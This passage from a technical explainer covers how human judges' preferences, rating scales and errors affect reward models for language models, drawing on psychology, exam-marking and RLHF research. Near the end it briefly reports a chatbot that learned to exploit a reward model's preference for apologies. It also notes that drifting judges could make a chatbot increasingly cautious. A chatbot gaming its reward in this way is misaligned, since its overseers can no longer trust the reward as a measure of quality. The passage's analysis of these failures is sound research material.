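Some people's preferences really do form loops for some carefully built choices, but noise and changing preferences explain much of what looks circular. All of these experiments used gambles, which have at least two attributes, so they are better evidence about what happens when a judge combines hidden cues than about judgments of one simple attribute.

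### Cycles in feedback for language models

Papers on reward learning often treat circular human preferences as an established fact. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that human preferences "exhibit cycles" but give no rate. They cite *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which more carefully describes whether individuals have circular preferences as a long-standing research topic and notes that a group can have them even if no individual does.

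The argument about groups is sound. If three judges rank three examples A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of majority preferences only if they contain no such cycle. Judges who interpret "harmful" differently could produce a cycle, but only with particular combinations of orders. If three judges each pick one of the six possible orders at random, their majority preferences form a cycle only 5.6% of the time.

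Most measured rates of intransitivity in comparisons of chatbot answers are for language models acting as judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found intransitive judgments in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model.

Such figures depend on what researchers count. Some look for chains in which A beats B and B beats C, and count a chain as broken if C beats A. A circular triad contains three broken chains, while a transitive triad contains one intact chain, so if 10.8% of chains are broken, 3.9% of triads are circular. Choosing at random would break 50% of chains and make 25% of triads circular.

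LFQA-HP-1M also contains 1.3 million human preferences, but most of them can't be used to measure how often people's preferences form cycles. More than nine in ten come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The data set counts one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher score. If this rule ranks A above B and B above C, then A is also later than C and has a higher score, so these preferences are always transitive, whatever the voters thought. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated data set of intransitive human preferences.

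The replication by Regenwetter and colleagues gives a rate for people, though for choices between gambles. Their published counts imply that 10.9% and 11.5% of triads were circular in the two sets with cash prizes, and 2.7% for gambles with other prizes, such as film rentals and books. The first two rates are close to the 12.7% that noise alone produces in the Bradley–Terry example, so a rate of around 10% for chatbot answers wouldn't show that people's preferences are truly circular.

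Researchers also disagree about how to explain loops in language models' own choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), no model's choices passed any transitivity test on all 12 sets of moral dilemmas. But a single order explained most sets reasonably well, and there was little evidence that the models switched between several orders. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for several orders. It also repeats its analysis separately for each prompt wording and each order of presentation, in case pooling them created the loops. This check is useful and would work for human judges too.

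### Reward models that allow cycles

Some reward models no longer assume one order. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each chatbot answer an ordinary score and a vector, which is a list of numbers that can represent a direction. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model compares answers $i$ and $j$ with

$$s(i, j) = \left[r_i - r_j\right] + v_i^\top W v_j$$

and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. The part in brackets is the Bradley–Terry model. The second part allows loops. The matrix $W$ is chosen so that swapping the two answers reverses the sign.

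In two dimensions, this second part can be the sine of the angle between the two vectors. If three answers have equal scores and their vectors point 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next with a score of 0.87, or 70% of the time, and no set of ordinary scores could produce this cycle.

If the ordinary scores are 2, 1 and 0 instead, the first answer beats the second 87% of the time, the second beats the third 87% of the time, and the first beats the third 76% of the time. The majority order is now transitive, but the rates still violate strong stochastic transitivity. So the cyclic part can also help when people have an order but the Bradley–Terry model gets the rates wrong.

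*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes an earlier design that uses only the vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that such a design sometimes can't represent an answer that beats every member of a loop. In two dimensions, the three evenly spaced vectors add up to zero, so a fourth answer's scores against them also add up to zero and can't all be positive. If each answer also has a separate ordinary score, the fourth answer can have a higher one than the other three.

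On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the hybrid improved on both the Bradley–Terry model and the vector-only design, for example by 1.23% with a small Gemma model. Its advantage was clearest on questions with ties, where several answers are equally good. This isn't evidence that people's preferences are circular, because ties don't imply cycles and the extra flexibility may help for other reasons.

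When preferences form a loop, no answer is best, so methods such as the one in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* look for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half of the time. If three answers form a loop and each beats the next equally often, the mixture gives each one a third of the time. This makes sense for overall preference between chatbot answers, but it is harder to use for a single attribute, because the weighted sum in a reward function requires a value for each item, and the cyclic part of the preferences describes pairs of items.

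### The case for one score

Reward models that assume one order can also perform very well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models with only the Bradley–Terry objective. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, beat all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks. This was largely due to better data. Training on about 290,000 carefully selected comparisons was enough to beat the previous best open model, which was almost nine times as large.

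In a smaller test, human checking raised the average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It raised the score by 3.2 points when they had guidelines for each comparison and tools such as search engines. Among reward models built on one 27-billion-parameter model, those with modified training objectives did worse on average than the original, although Liu and colleagues warn that this may not apply to other models.

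These results support spending money on better judgments before adding a cyclic part, but they don't show that cycles are harmless. The benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model can pick out answers already marked as better, so a model that handled cycles correctly would score little higher. They also measure overall quality, correctness and safety rather than how well a component orders items by one attribute.

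For a single attribute, a designer can test the assumption directly with modest effort. Tversky recommends comparing a few well-chosen items many times rather than many items a few times. As the number of items grows, the largest possible share of circular triads falls towards 25%, which is also the rate for random answers, so counting circular triads can no longer distinguish a consistently circular judge from a random one. Good items to test are sets of three texts that are each worst on a different cue. If the same judge repeatedly produces the same loop when the order of presentation is randomised, asking about each cue separately will probably help more than fitting a more complicated model to the answers.

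## How a judge's scale shifts over time

Reward learning projects can collect judgments for weeks or months. A judge who gives a text a 4 for harmfulness in the first week may give the same text a 3 in the sixth. A change in one text's rating may be the ordinary noise in repeated judgments, but if the ratings of most texts move in the same direction, the way the judge turns the attribute into ratings has changed. Collecting more ratings in the sixth week won't average out this change, which is called scale drift.

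### Thresholds, noise and meaning

A judge's thresholds for each rating may move over time. Suppose they all rise between Friday and Monday, so a text has to seem more harmful on Monday to get the same rating. Each day's ratings still order that day's texts correctly, but a text from Monday may get a lower rating than a milder text from Friday. This kind of drift doesn't affect pairwise comparisons, because they don't use thresholds.

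Answers may also become less noisy as judges practice, or noisier as judges get tired. Within a session, extra noise causes more errors, but collecting more answers can make up for them.

A change in a judge's noise between sessions can reverse the order of two texts' average ratings. With the five-point scale and thresholds from the cumulative logit example (−2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2), a fresh judge gives a text with a latent value of 2 an average rating of 4.20. If fatigue doubles the noise, the average falls to 3.83, because the scale stops at 5. The fresh judge gives a milder text, with a latent value of 1.5, an average of 3.94. So if the judge rates the milder text while fresh and the worse one while tired, the milder text gets the higher average.

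Finally, the judge may redefine the attribute. For example, a judge might order the five cup positions by horizontal distance on Friday and by straight-line distance on Monday. Each day's answers all fit a single order, but the two orders barely agree, and adding a constant to Monday's ratings cannot reconcile them. If the judge switches mid-session, the comparisons within that session can form a loop.

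| What changes | Order within a session | Order across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Survives if they move only between sessions | Ratings can reverse it; comparisons are unaffected |
| Noise | Survives on average, with more or fewer errors | Average ratings can reverse it, especially near the ends of the scale |
| Meaning of the attribute | Consistent, but possibly for the wrong attribute | The sessions measure different things |

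*Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes a rater's gradual departure from shared criteria during a session from differences in how raters apply the criteria in separate sessions. If a rater's thresholds rise during a session, texts at the end get lower ratings than equally harmful texts at the start, so the order within that session also becomes less accurate.

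### How neighbouring items change a rating

The previous item can also affect how a judge rates the next one. In a contrast effect, a very harmful text makes the next one seem milder. In assimilation, the judge's rating moves towards the previous item, so the next text seems more harmful.

Much of the evidence for contrast comes from schools. In an experiment by Hales and Tokar, which Meadows and Billington describe in a review of research on exam marking, student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. Other studies found the same effect with practising teachers and real science reports, where two contrasting reports beforehand had a stronger effect than one. Contrast affected average essays more than very good or very bad ones, which is a problem for a designer who wants judges to order the middle of a scale.

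Researchers tried warning markers about contrast effects, asking them to sort the essays into rough groups first, and giving them model essays to refer to, but none of these removed the effect. In some experiments the effect faded as markers settled into a standard, but in another it was no weaker when the contrasting essays came late in the series.

#### Range–frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a theory of how the whole set of items affects a rating. According to range–frequency theory, people compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, which applies the theory to satisfaction with payments, gives the formula as

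$$J_i = wR_i + (1 - w)F_i$$

where $J_i$ is the judgment of item $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight $w$ sets how much the range counts. With $N$ items and $S_i$ for the latent value of item $i$,

$$R_i = \frac{S_i - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad F_i = \frac{\text{rank}_i - 1}{N - 1}$$

where the lowest item has rank 1.

Suppose a judge weights range and rank equally and rates harmfulness from 1 to 5, so that the rating is $1 + 4J_i$. The table shows how this judge would rate one text, with a latent value of 5, in three sets.

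| Latent values in the set | Range position | Rank position | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, **5**, 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 0, **5**, 7, 9, 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, **5** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

The same text is rated anywhere from 2.5 to 5, depending on the set it appears in. Within each set, the ratings preserve the order of the latent values, because a higher latent value always means a higher range position and a higher rank. Comparing ratings from different sets can give the wrong order. For example, the text with a latent value of 7 gets a 3.4 in the second set, slightly less than the 3.5 that the milder text gets in the first.

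The theory also implies that average ratings respond to the items less reliably than a designer might assume. The rank positions in a set without ties always average 0.5, so a judge who went by rank alone would give any set of texts an average rating of 3, however harmful or harmless the texts were. Real judges also use the range, so their averages do reflect the items to some extent. Experiments on tips, wages and the sweetness of drinks, among other things, give the theory considerable support. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) used it to study how people evaluate hypothetical students from their exam scores, a task closer to rating texts.

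### When bad examples become rare

Range and rank both change if one kind of item becomes rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues ran seven studies with Harvard students to test how this affects yes-or-no judgments (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018).

In the basic version, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, with colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there. The first group judged the same colours the same way at the start and the end. By the end, the second group called some colours blue that they had earlier called not blue.

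The researchers then replaced the dots with 60 computer-generated faces, from unthreatening to very threatening, and asked whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, participants judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats. In the last study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

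The table gives the effect sizes Levari and colleagues report. Each coefficient measures how much the change in answers over time differed from the change in a group for whom nothing became rarer or more common, and how this difference depended on the item's position between the two extremes. The coefficients are on a log-odds scale and don't translate directly into a number of dots or faces.

| Items | Participants | Condition | Coefficient |
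|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | Blue becomes rare | 12.5 |
| Dots | 39 | Same, with a warning that it will | 21.7 |
| Dots | 91 | Same, no instruction to be consistent | 22.0 |
| | | Instructed to be consistent | 27.8 |
| | | Instructed and offered a bonus | 15.3 |
| Dots | 37 | Gradual fall | 15.9 |
| | | Sudden fall | 15.3 |
| Dots | 22 | Blue becomes more common | −8.1 |
| Faces | 48 | Threats become rare | 4.8 |
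| Proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals become rare | 5.1 |

Warnings and instructions didn't prevent the shift. The bonus reduced it significantly, but most of it remained. The bonus was only $10 for the five most consistent participants, so a larger one might reduce the shift further. The smaller coefficients for faces and proposals aren't evidence that complex judgments are more stable, because the scales and numbers of trials differed.

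Participants in the dot studies shifted their threshold for calling a dot blue, but they still called bluer dots blue more often than purpler ones. This preserved order matters for reward learning. Range–frequency theory explains the shift without any change in how the dots look. Once most dots are purple, an ambiguous dot ranks higher in blueness among the dots a person has seen, so they judge it bluer than before.

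#### Later studies

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found the same effect with online participants and found that feedback reversed it. They preregistered the experiment, fixing the plan in advance. The analysis covers 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 dots.

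Without feedback, people again called more dots blue after blue dots became rarer, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue. In a pilot, the shift was 0.6 standard deviations without feedback and 1.2 in the opposite direction with it. People's ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the main change was again in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people adjust their answers to whatever they can monitor. Without feedback, they notice that they rarely answer "blue" any more and start giving that answer more readily, but when feedback shows them that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, they become more cautious. This caution is well known from searches for rare targets. In a simulated airport baggage check, people missed a much larger share of the weapons when only 2% of bags contained one than when half did.

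A second experiment, with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, gave a similar result with one exception. People who had first done the task with feedback did not expand the category when they later did it without feedback. An earlier job may therefore affect how a judge's threshold shifts during the current one.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) questions whether the effect is universal. It cites later work by Levari in which stretching the range of the rare category at the same time reduced or eliminated the shift, which fits range–frequency theory. It also cites two studies by Devine and colleagues that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's, a difference the theory doesn't explain by itself. Dolan (2022) reports in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization* that Devine's team studied whether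 seeing mostly thin bodies changes what people consider a normal weight. People's existing ideas about a category may affect how easily its boundary moves.

Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on the same kind of sequence. It shifted in the opposite direction from the human judges and missed 39% of the items in the rare category. A trained classifier that replaces human judges may therefore drift in a different direction than they would.

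#### What this means during training

Training is supposed to make bad examples rare. Suppose judges label a chatbot's texts as harmful or harmless after each round of training. In the first round, the texts' latent harmfulness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and judges flag anything above 1, which is 16% of texts. Further training then lowers the mean to −1. With a fixed threshold, judges would flag only 2.3% of texts. If their threshold has dropped to 0.2, they flag 11.5%, and the designer greatly underestimates how much the chatbot has improved.

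The labels also contradict each other. A text with a latent value of 0.5 is labelled harmless in the first round and harmful in the second. A reward component trained on both rounds gets both labels, and one trained only on the second will penalise texts the designer was originally happy with. If this happens every round, the chatbot could become more and more cautious. Judges who get feedback on every answer might instead become more lenient and overlook the few harmful texts that remain.

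No experiment in this group used chatbot texts, so the size of the effect for such texts is unknown. A moving threshold is also sometimes appropriate. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out. Similarly, a designer who only wants to find the worst of today's outputs may not mind if the threshold moves, but one applying a fixed safety standard needs it to stay the same.

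### Severity drift in examination marking

Exam boards have measured drift for decades, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on the day an examiner reads the essay. A more severe examiner is one who gives lower marks.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods of essay scoring and found that it drifted towards the mean. This kind of drift can leave the group average unchanged, because harsh raters become milder while mild ones become harsher. But a correction that uses one severity estimate per rater for all five periods would adjust too little at the start and too much at the end. Hoskens and Wilson also gave supervisors feedback on drift to pass on to their raters, but the comparison with a control condition failed, probably because supervisors' knowledge spread between the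 conditions.

An individual examiner's severity can change within days. In a study by Congdon and McQueen, which Meadows and Billington describe, 16 trained examiners marked writing over seven days, and ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Experience seems to reduce these shifts. When three groups rated students' acting over a month, theatre enthusiasts' severity changed nearly twice as much as experts', and novices' changed nearly twice as much as enthusiasts'.

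Other studies, including one that followed judges for ten years, found little drift. Meadows and Billington call the evidence contradictory. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers 2002 to 2014, found that individual raters' severity and consistency weren't stable, so their behaviour in one exam poorly predicted their behaviour in the next.

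Average drift tends to be small. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) analysed quality checks on a national English writing test for pupils in England. A panel of experts had set the "true" marks for these checks. Most changes over the marking period weren't significant. But on the shorter writing task, new markers started 0.9 marks too severe and became half a mark more lenient by the fifth check. Experienced markers started 0.4 marks too severe and became a quarter of a mark more lenient.

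The new markers' drift was therefore as large as the initial difference between the two groups, and it brought them closer to the right marks. These markers knew they were being checked and could lose the job, so drift may be larger in ordinary marking. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, by the testing company Measurement Inc., reports that cumulative drift changed students' results by less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. A large team of trained raters can be quite stable even if its individual members drift.

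*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) compares drift with differences between judges more directly. Two reviewers scored recordings from the same nine batches of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. One gave lower scores in every batch, by 0.77 standard deviations on average, with the gap ranging from 0.53 to 0.90. After allowing for sampling error, the published figures imply that the gap varied between batches with a standard deviation of about 0.11, a seventh of its average. The reviewers' severity relative to each other was therefore fairly steady, but this comparison cannot detect any drift they had in common.

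### What a shift does to the order

A drift that is small compared with the differences between judges can still be large compared with the differences between items. Suppose text X is more harmful than text Y by 0.2, and the judge's impression of each text has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the judge rates both in one session, on a scale fine enough to record any difference, the chance of ordering them correctly is

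$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.28) = 61\%$$

Now suppose the judge rates Y in one session and X in a later one, after a shift that lowers every rating by 0.5. The expected difference is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the chance falls to

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.42) = 34\%$$

The judge is now more likely to get the order wrong than right, and averaging more ratings makes a wrong order even more likely. With ten ratings of each text, the chance of a correct order rises to 81% if both texts are rated in the same session, but falls to 9% if they are rated on opposite sides of the shift. The shift does less harm when the true gap is wider. At a gap of 1, it lowers single-rating accuracy from 92% to 76%.

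The direction of the shift also matters. If the judge had rated X before the shift and Y after it, the shift would have helped, and accuracy would be 84%. Assigning texts to sessions at random gives an average accuracy of 59%, only slightly below the original 61%, so drift then adds just a little noise. But a chatbot's later outputs don't exist yet during the first session, so the judge has to rate all of them after the shift.

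### Why common drift looks like progress

Zhang and Esposito ran into this problem with the interviewing agent. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches on nine groups of criteria. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch, a stricter one joined in late May, and another worked on a single batch. The basic model of a score is

$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt}$$

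where $\theta_t$ is the agent's quality in batch $t$, $\gamma_r$ is a constant for reviewer $r$ (negative for a strict one), and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ is noise for recording $i$.

After correcting for who scored what, the researchers found that quality rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month. They could make this correction because the reviewers' batches overlapped. The raw average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month because the stricter reviewer's arrival lowered later scores.

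Overlap doesn't help if all reviewers drift together. Let $c_t$ be any change over time. Then

$$\theta_t + \gamma_r = (\theta_t + c_t) + (\gamma_r - c_t)$$

so an agent that improves by $c_t$ with steady reviewers gives the same scores as a steady agent whose reviewers become more lenient by $c_t$. If the agent had stayed the same and every reviewer had become 0.1 standard deviations more lenient each month, the data would look almost exactly as they do. More recordings or more reviewers wouldn't settle the matter, nor would relying on the one reviewer who was there throughout. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and simply assume that the reviewers' common standard didn't move.

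Other evidence suggests that the agent did improve. Scores rose mainly on the criteria that the engineers had worked on, and support tickets about interviews, which don't depend on the reviewers, fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But the mix of candidates and jobs also changed during the study, which could have affected both scores and complaints, so the tickets are better evidence that the agent improved than of how much it improved.

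Some criteria also depended more than others on a reviewer's personal standard. The two main reviewers were 1.40 standard deviations apart on latency, where they had to decide how long a pause is too long, but they nearly agreed on whether the video froze. The reviewer who was stricter on most criteria was more lenient about critical failures. If drift follows the same pattern, attributes judged by degree need closer monitoring than those judged as present or absent, and a designer has to estimate the shift for each attribute separately.

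### Anchor items

Anchor items are items that judges rate again in every session, mixed in with new ones. Their content never changes, so if their ratings fall by 0.5 on average, the judges' scale has moved by about 0.5. This determines $c_t$ in the equation above. Testing organisations do something similar, called trend scoring. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato explain that raters on a later occasion rescore a set of responses from an earlier one. The set may contain equal numbers from each score category or follow the original distribution of scores.

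If each rating has noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and one judge rates $m$ anchors in both sessions, the standard error of the estimated shift is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

With noise of 0.5 and 20 anchors, the standard error of the estimated shift is 0.16. In the earlier example, subtracting the estimated shift brings accuracy back up from 34% to just under 61%. However, any error in the estimate affects every item in the session equally, so collecting more ratings doesn't average it out. Even with unlimited ratings of X and Y, a judge's corrected scores would put them in the wrong order about 10% of the time. With 100 anchors, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the scores would put X and Y in the wrong order less than 1% of the time.

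*LLM Judges as Raters* tested anchors on language models that grade essays, where a software update can suddenly change how severely they grade. Re-scoring 20 fixed essays detected four of five shifts in severity between versions, and detecting the smallest shift would have taken about 100 essays. One update made a group of students appear to decline by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and calibration with anchors reduced this false decline to 0.1 points. Calibration did not remove the models' disagreements about particular essays, because a correction to the whole scale can't change the order of essays within a session.

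Human judges, unlike a freshly prompted model, may remember the anchors and repeat their old ratings, which would hide the drift. Using a large pool of anchors and showing only some in each session makes this less likely. The anchors also need to cover the whole scale. If a judge becomes stricter about mild insults but not about threats, a set of anchors containing only threats will not show the change.

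Anchors can help distinguish the kinds of change. If the ratings of all the anchors move in the same direction, the judge's thresholds have probably shifted. If repeated ratings become more scattered without a common direction, the noise has grown. If the anchors change order and keep the new order when the judge rates them again, the judge may have redefined the attribute. This last test works only if the likely definitions would order some of the anchors differently.

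Clearly harmful anchors also stop harmful texts from becoming rare in the judge's workload, even when the chatbot produces hardly any. Range–frequency theory and the stable groups in Levari and colleagues' studies both suggest that this would keep the threshold steadier. However, the judge may have to spend much of their time on old texts to hold the share of harmful texts at its original level.

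### Models that follow the judge over time

The static many-facet Rasch model gives each judge one severity for the whole project. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* adds two effects that depend on the order in which a judge rates the items. It treats the judge's severity towards the current item as normally distributed around

$$\rho_r\,\theta^{t-1}$$

where $\theta^{t-1}$ is the latent value of the item just before it and $\rho_r$ measures how much judge $r$ reacts to it. Higher severity means lower ratings, so a positive $\rho_r$ is a contrast effect and a negative one is assimilation.

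For example, suppose a judge with $\rho_r = 0.2$ is equally likely to give a text either of two neighbouring ratings when the previous text had a latent value of 0. If the previous text was instead very harmful, with a latent value of 2, the judge's expected severity rises by 0.4 and the chance of the higher of the two ratings falls to 40%. If the previous text had a latent value of −2, that chance rises to 60%. The model estimates this effect for each judge and removes it from the items' latent values. It accounts for only the previous item, so it may miss some of the stronger contrast that teachers showed after two items.

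The other addition accounts for practice and fatigue by letting discrimination follow a smooth curve over the session. Discrimination is how sharply ratings respond to differences in the latent value, and it might rise while judges warm up and fall as they tire. The curve describes the average judge, so it won't show if one person tires after 30 texts and another after 300.

Neither addition captures gradual drift in severity, such as a judge becoming steadily stricter over a month. That requires a model in which severity changes over time. Such models exist, but they can't separate drift that all judges share from a change in the items unless some items stay fixed. They also need a record of the order in which each judge saw the items, which annotation platforms can easily store.

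Designers can reduce sequence effects before any modelling by giving each judge a different random order. Exam boards often don't do this. Examiners at AQA, an English exam board, mark one school at a time, so consecutive essays tend to come from the same school. Showing judges all the outputs of one chatbot version in a row would create the same problem.

### Comparing old and new items in one session

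A judge can also compare an old text directly with a new one. Any shift in the judge's scale then applies to both texts and cancels out. In the example with a true gap of 0.2, this restores accuracy to 61% without estimating the shift. *An investigation of standard maintaining in GCSE English* gives this as the advantage of Thurstone's method for exams. Examiners compare scripts directly, so they don't rely on an internal standard that may differ between examiners. Researchers have often used the method to compare exam standards between years.

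Judges have to compare old texts directly with new ones. If they compare only old texts with each other in March and only new texts with each other in June, nothing connects the two sets, and the Bradley–Terry model can't place them on one scale. With only a few connecting pairs, the relative position of the two sets would depend heavily on a few judgments. Judges also shouldn't know which text is older, because they may expect the newer version to be better.

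Comparisons don't make a tired judge more accurate, and the designer still needs anchored ratings to set a cut-off for harm. Comparisons also can't correct for a change in how judges define the attribute. If judges in March took "harmful" to mean physically dangerous and judges in June include insults, the June judges will order both old and new texts by the broader definition. The designer can check for this by having the June judges repeat some of the March comparisons, but still has to decide which definition the reward component should learn.

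## What judgment errors do to the learned reward component

Some judgment errors fade as a designer collects more answers, while others become a permanent part of the reward component. Whether errors fade depends more on which answers are wrong than on how many.

### Random reversals

Suppose a judge would pick item A over item B with probability $P$, but records the opposite of what they meant in a share $\varepsilon$ of all comparisons, whatever the items are. The recorded answer favours A if the judge picks A and records it correctly, or picks B and reverses it:

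$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

This is the lapse formula with a lapse rate of 2ε. If the judge reverses 20% of answers, a 90% preference becomes 74%, a 60% preference becomes 56%, and a 50% preference stays at 50%. As long as ε is below one half, the item preferred more often without errors is still preferred more often with them, so with enough data the component still learns the right order.

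Reversals still increase the amount of data needed. When A and B are nearly tied, a reversal rate of ε multiplies A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, but single answers vary as much as before. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that reversals also multiply the average training update by 1 − 2ε without making it any less noisy. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of answers, so the designer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons to get the same relative precision.

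| Share of answers reversed | Comparisons needed near a tie, relative to none reversed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

If the true gap between two items is 0.4 in Bradley–Terry units, the judge picks the right item 60% of the time, and the majority of about 67 comparisons is right with 95% probability. If 20% of the judgments are reversed, reaching the same probability takes about 190 comparisons.

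Judgment errors remove even more information about the gap when a pair is easy. If $P$ is 90% and the judge reverses 20% of answers, estimating the gap equally well takes almost six times as many comparisons as it would with no reversals. The order of such a pair is still clear after a few answers, so this matters mainly to a designer who needs the size of the gap.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately reversed labels in several preference data sets and found that the reward models' accuracy was fairly robust, while their predicted probabilities changed. On the UltraFeedback data set, the calibration error (the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates) fell from 0.183 with no labels reversed to 0.086 with 30% reversed. The original model was probably overconfident, and the noise happened to reduce its confidence.

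A designer can also build the reversals into the model. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) put the formula for $P'$ into their training objective and estimate ε from held-out comparisons. Using the training comparisons would underestimate ε, because a neural network can fit those almost perfectly, including the mistakes.

Another option is a symmetric loss, which doesn't require an estimate of ε. Let $\ell(z)$ be the penalty when the component favours the recorded winner by $z$, and suppose $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals a constant $C$. With random reversals, the expected penalty is

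$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon C$$

so whichever component has the lowest expected penalty without reversals still has it with them. The usual Bradley–Terry loss lacks this property. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends the argument to judges who reverse "first" and "second" answers at different rates.

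Real judges err mostly on pairs with similar values of the attribute, which does less harm than reversing answers at random. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows that if errors get rarer as the gap between the two values grows, the learned reward component still puts examples in the right order, and comparisons with large gaps keep almost their full weight.

#### How much the lost data costs

The final system may suffer much less than these sample sizes suggest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much true reward a system gains when it optimizes a learned one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on how far the system may move from its original behaviour, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, they find that the gain grows roughly as

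$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The logarithm comes from a selection problem. The best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean, and $M$ comparisons cover every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. Bradley–Terry noise doesn't change this growth rate, because each answer is compared many times and the errors average out in its share of wins.

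In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human judge and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for training smaller reward models. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Reversing 20% of the judgments would reduce the effective number of comparisons from 300,000 to 108,000. If $K$ isn't the limiting factor, the formula implies that this would lower the gain by only about 4%. This figure is rough because the theory covers Bradley–Terry noise and the experiments used no human judges.

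### Errors that follow a visible cue

Suppose judges make no random mistakes beyond ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, but longer texts seem more harmful to them. Text A is 100 words long and has a latent harmfulness of 1.0, while text B is 300 words long and has a latent harmfulness of 0.5. If every 100 words add 0.4 to perceived harmfulness, judges perceive A as 1.4 and B as 1.7, so they call B more harmful 57% of the time.

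Collecting more comparisons makes the mistake more likely. With 101 answers, the majority favours B about 93% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does. If judges instead saw the true gap and reversed 20% of their answers at random, the majority of a large set of answers would almost always favour A.

Consistency checks don't reveal the problem either. Xing shows that if each item has its own fixed bonus $b_i$, the Bradley–Terry model fits the answers perfectly with scores

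$$r_i = \beta R_i + b_i$$

where $R_i$ is the intended value and β is the judge's attention. The answers form no more cycles than any other Bradley–Terry data, and judges who share the bias agree with one another. Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate the intended value from attention and default tendencies, so a larger network trained on the same answers won't help.

The designer has to add information from outside the answers. One way is to compare texts of the same length. Another is to include length as a separate term in the model and drop it from the finished component. This second method works only if some long texts are mild and some short ones are harmful. It also assumes that length is unrelated to the attribute, but a longer set of dangerous instructions may really be more harmful.

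Optimization can turn a small bias of this kind into a large one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and a chatbot trained on it that learned to exploit this.

#### Telling shared errors from random ones

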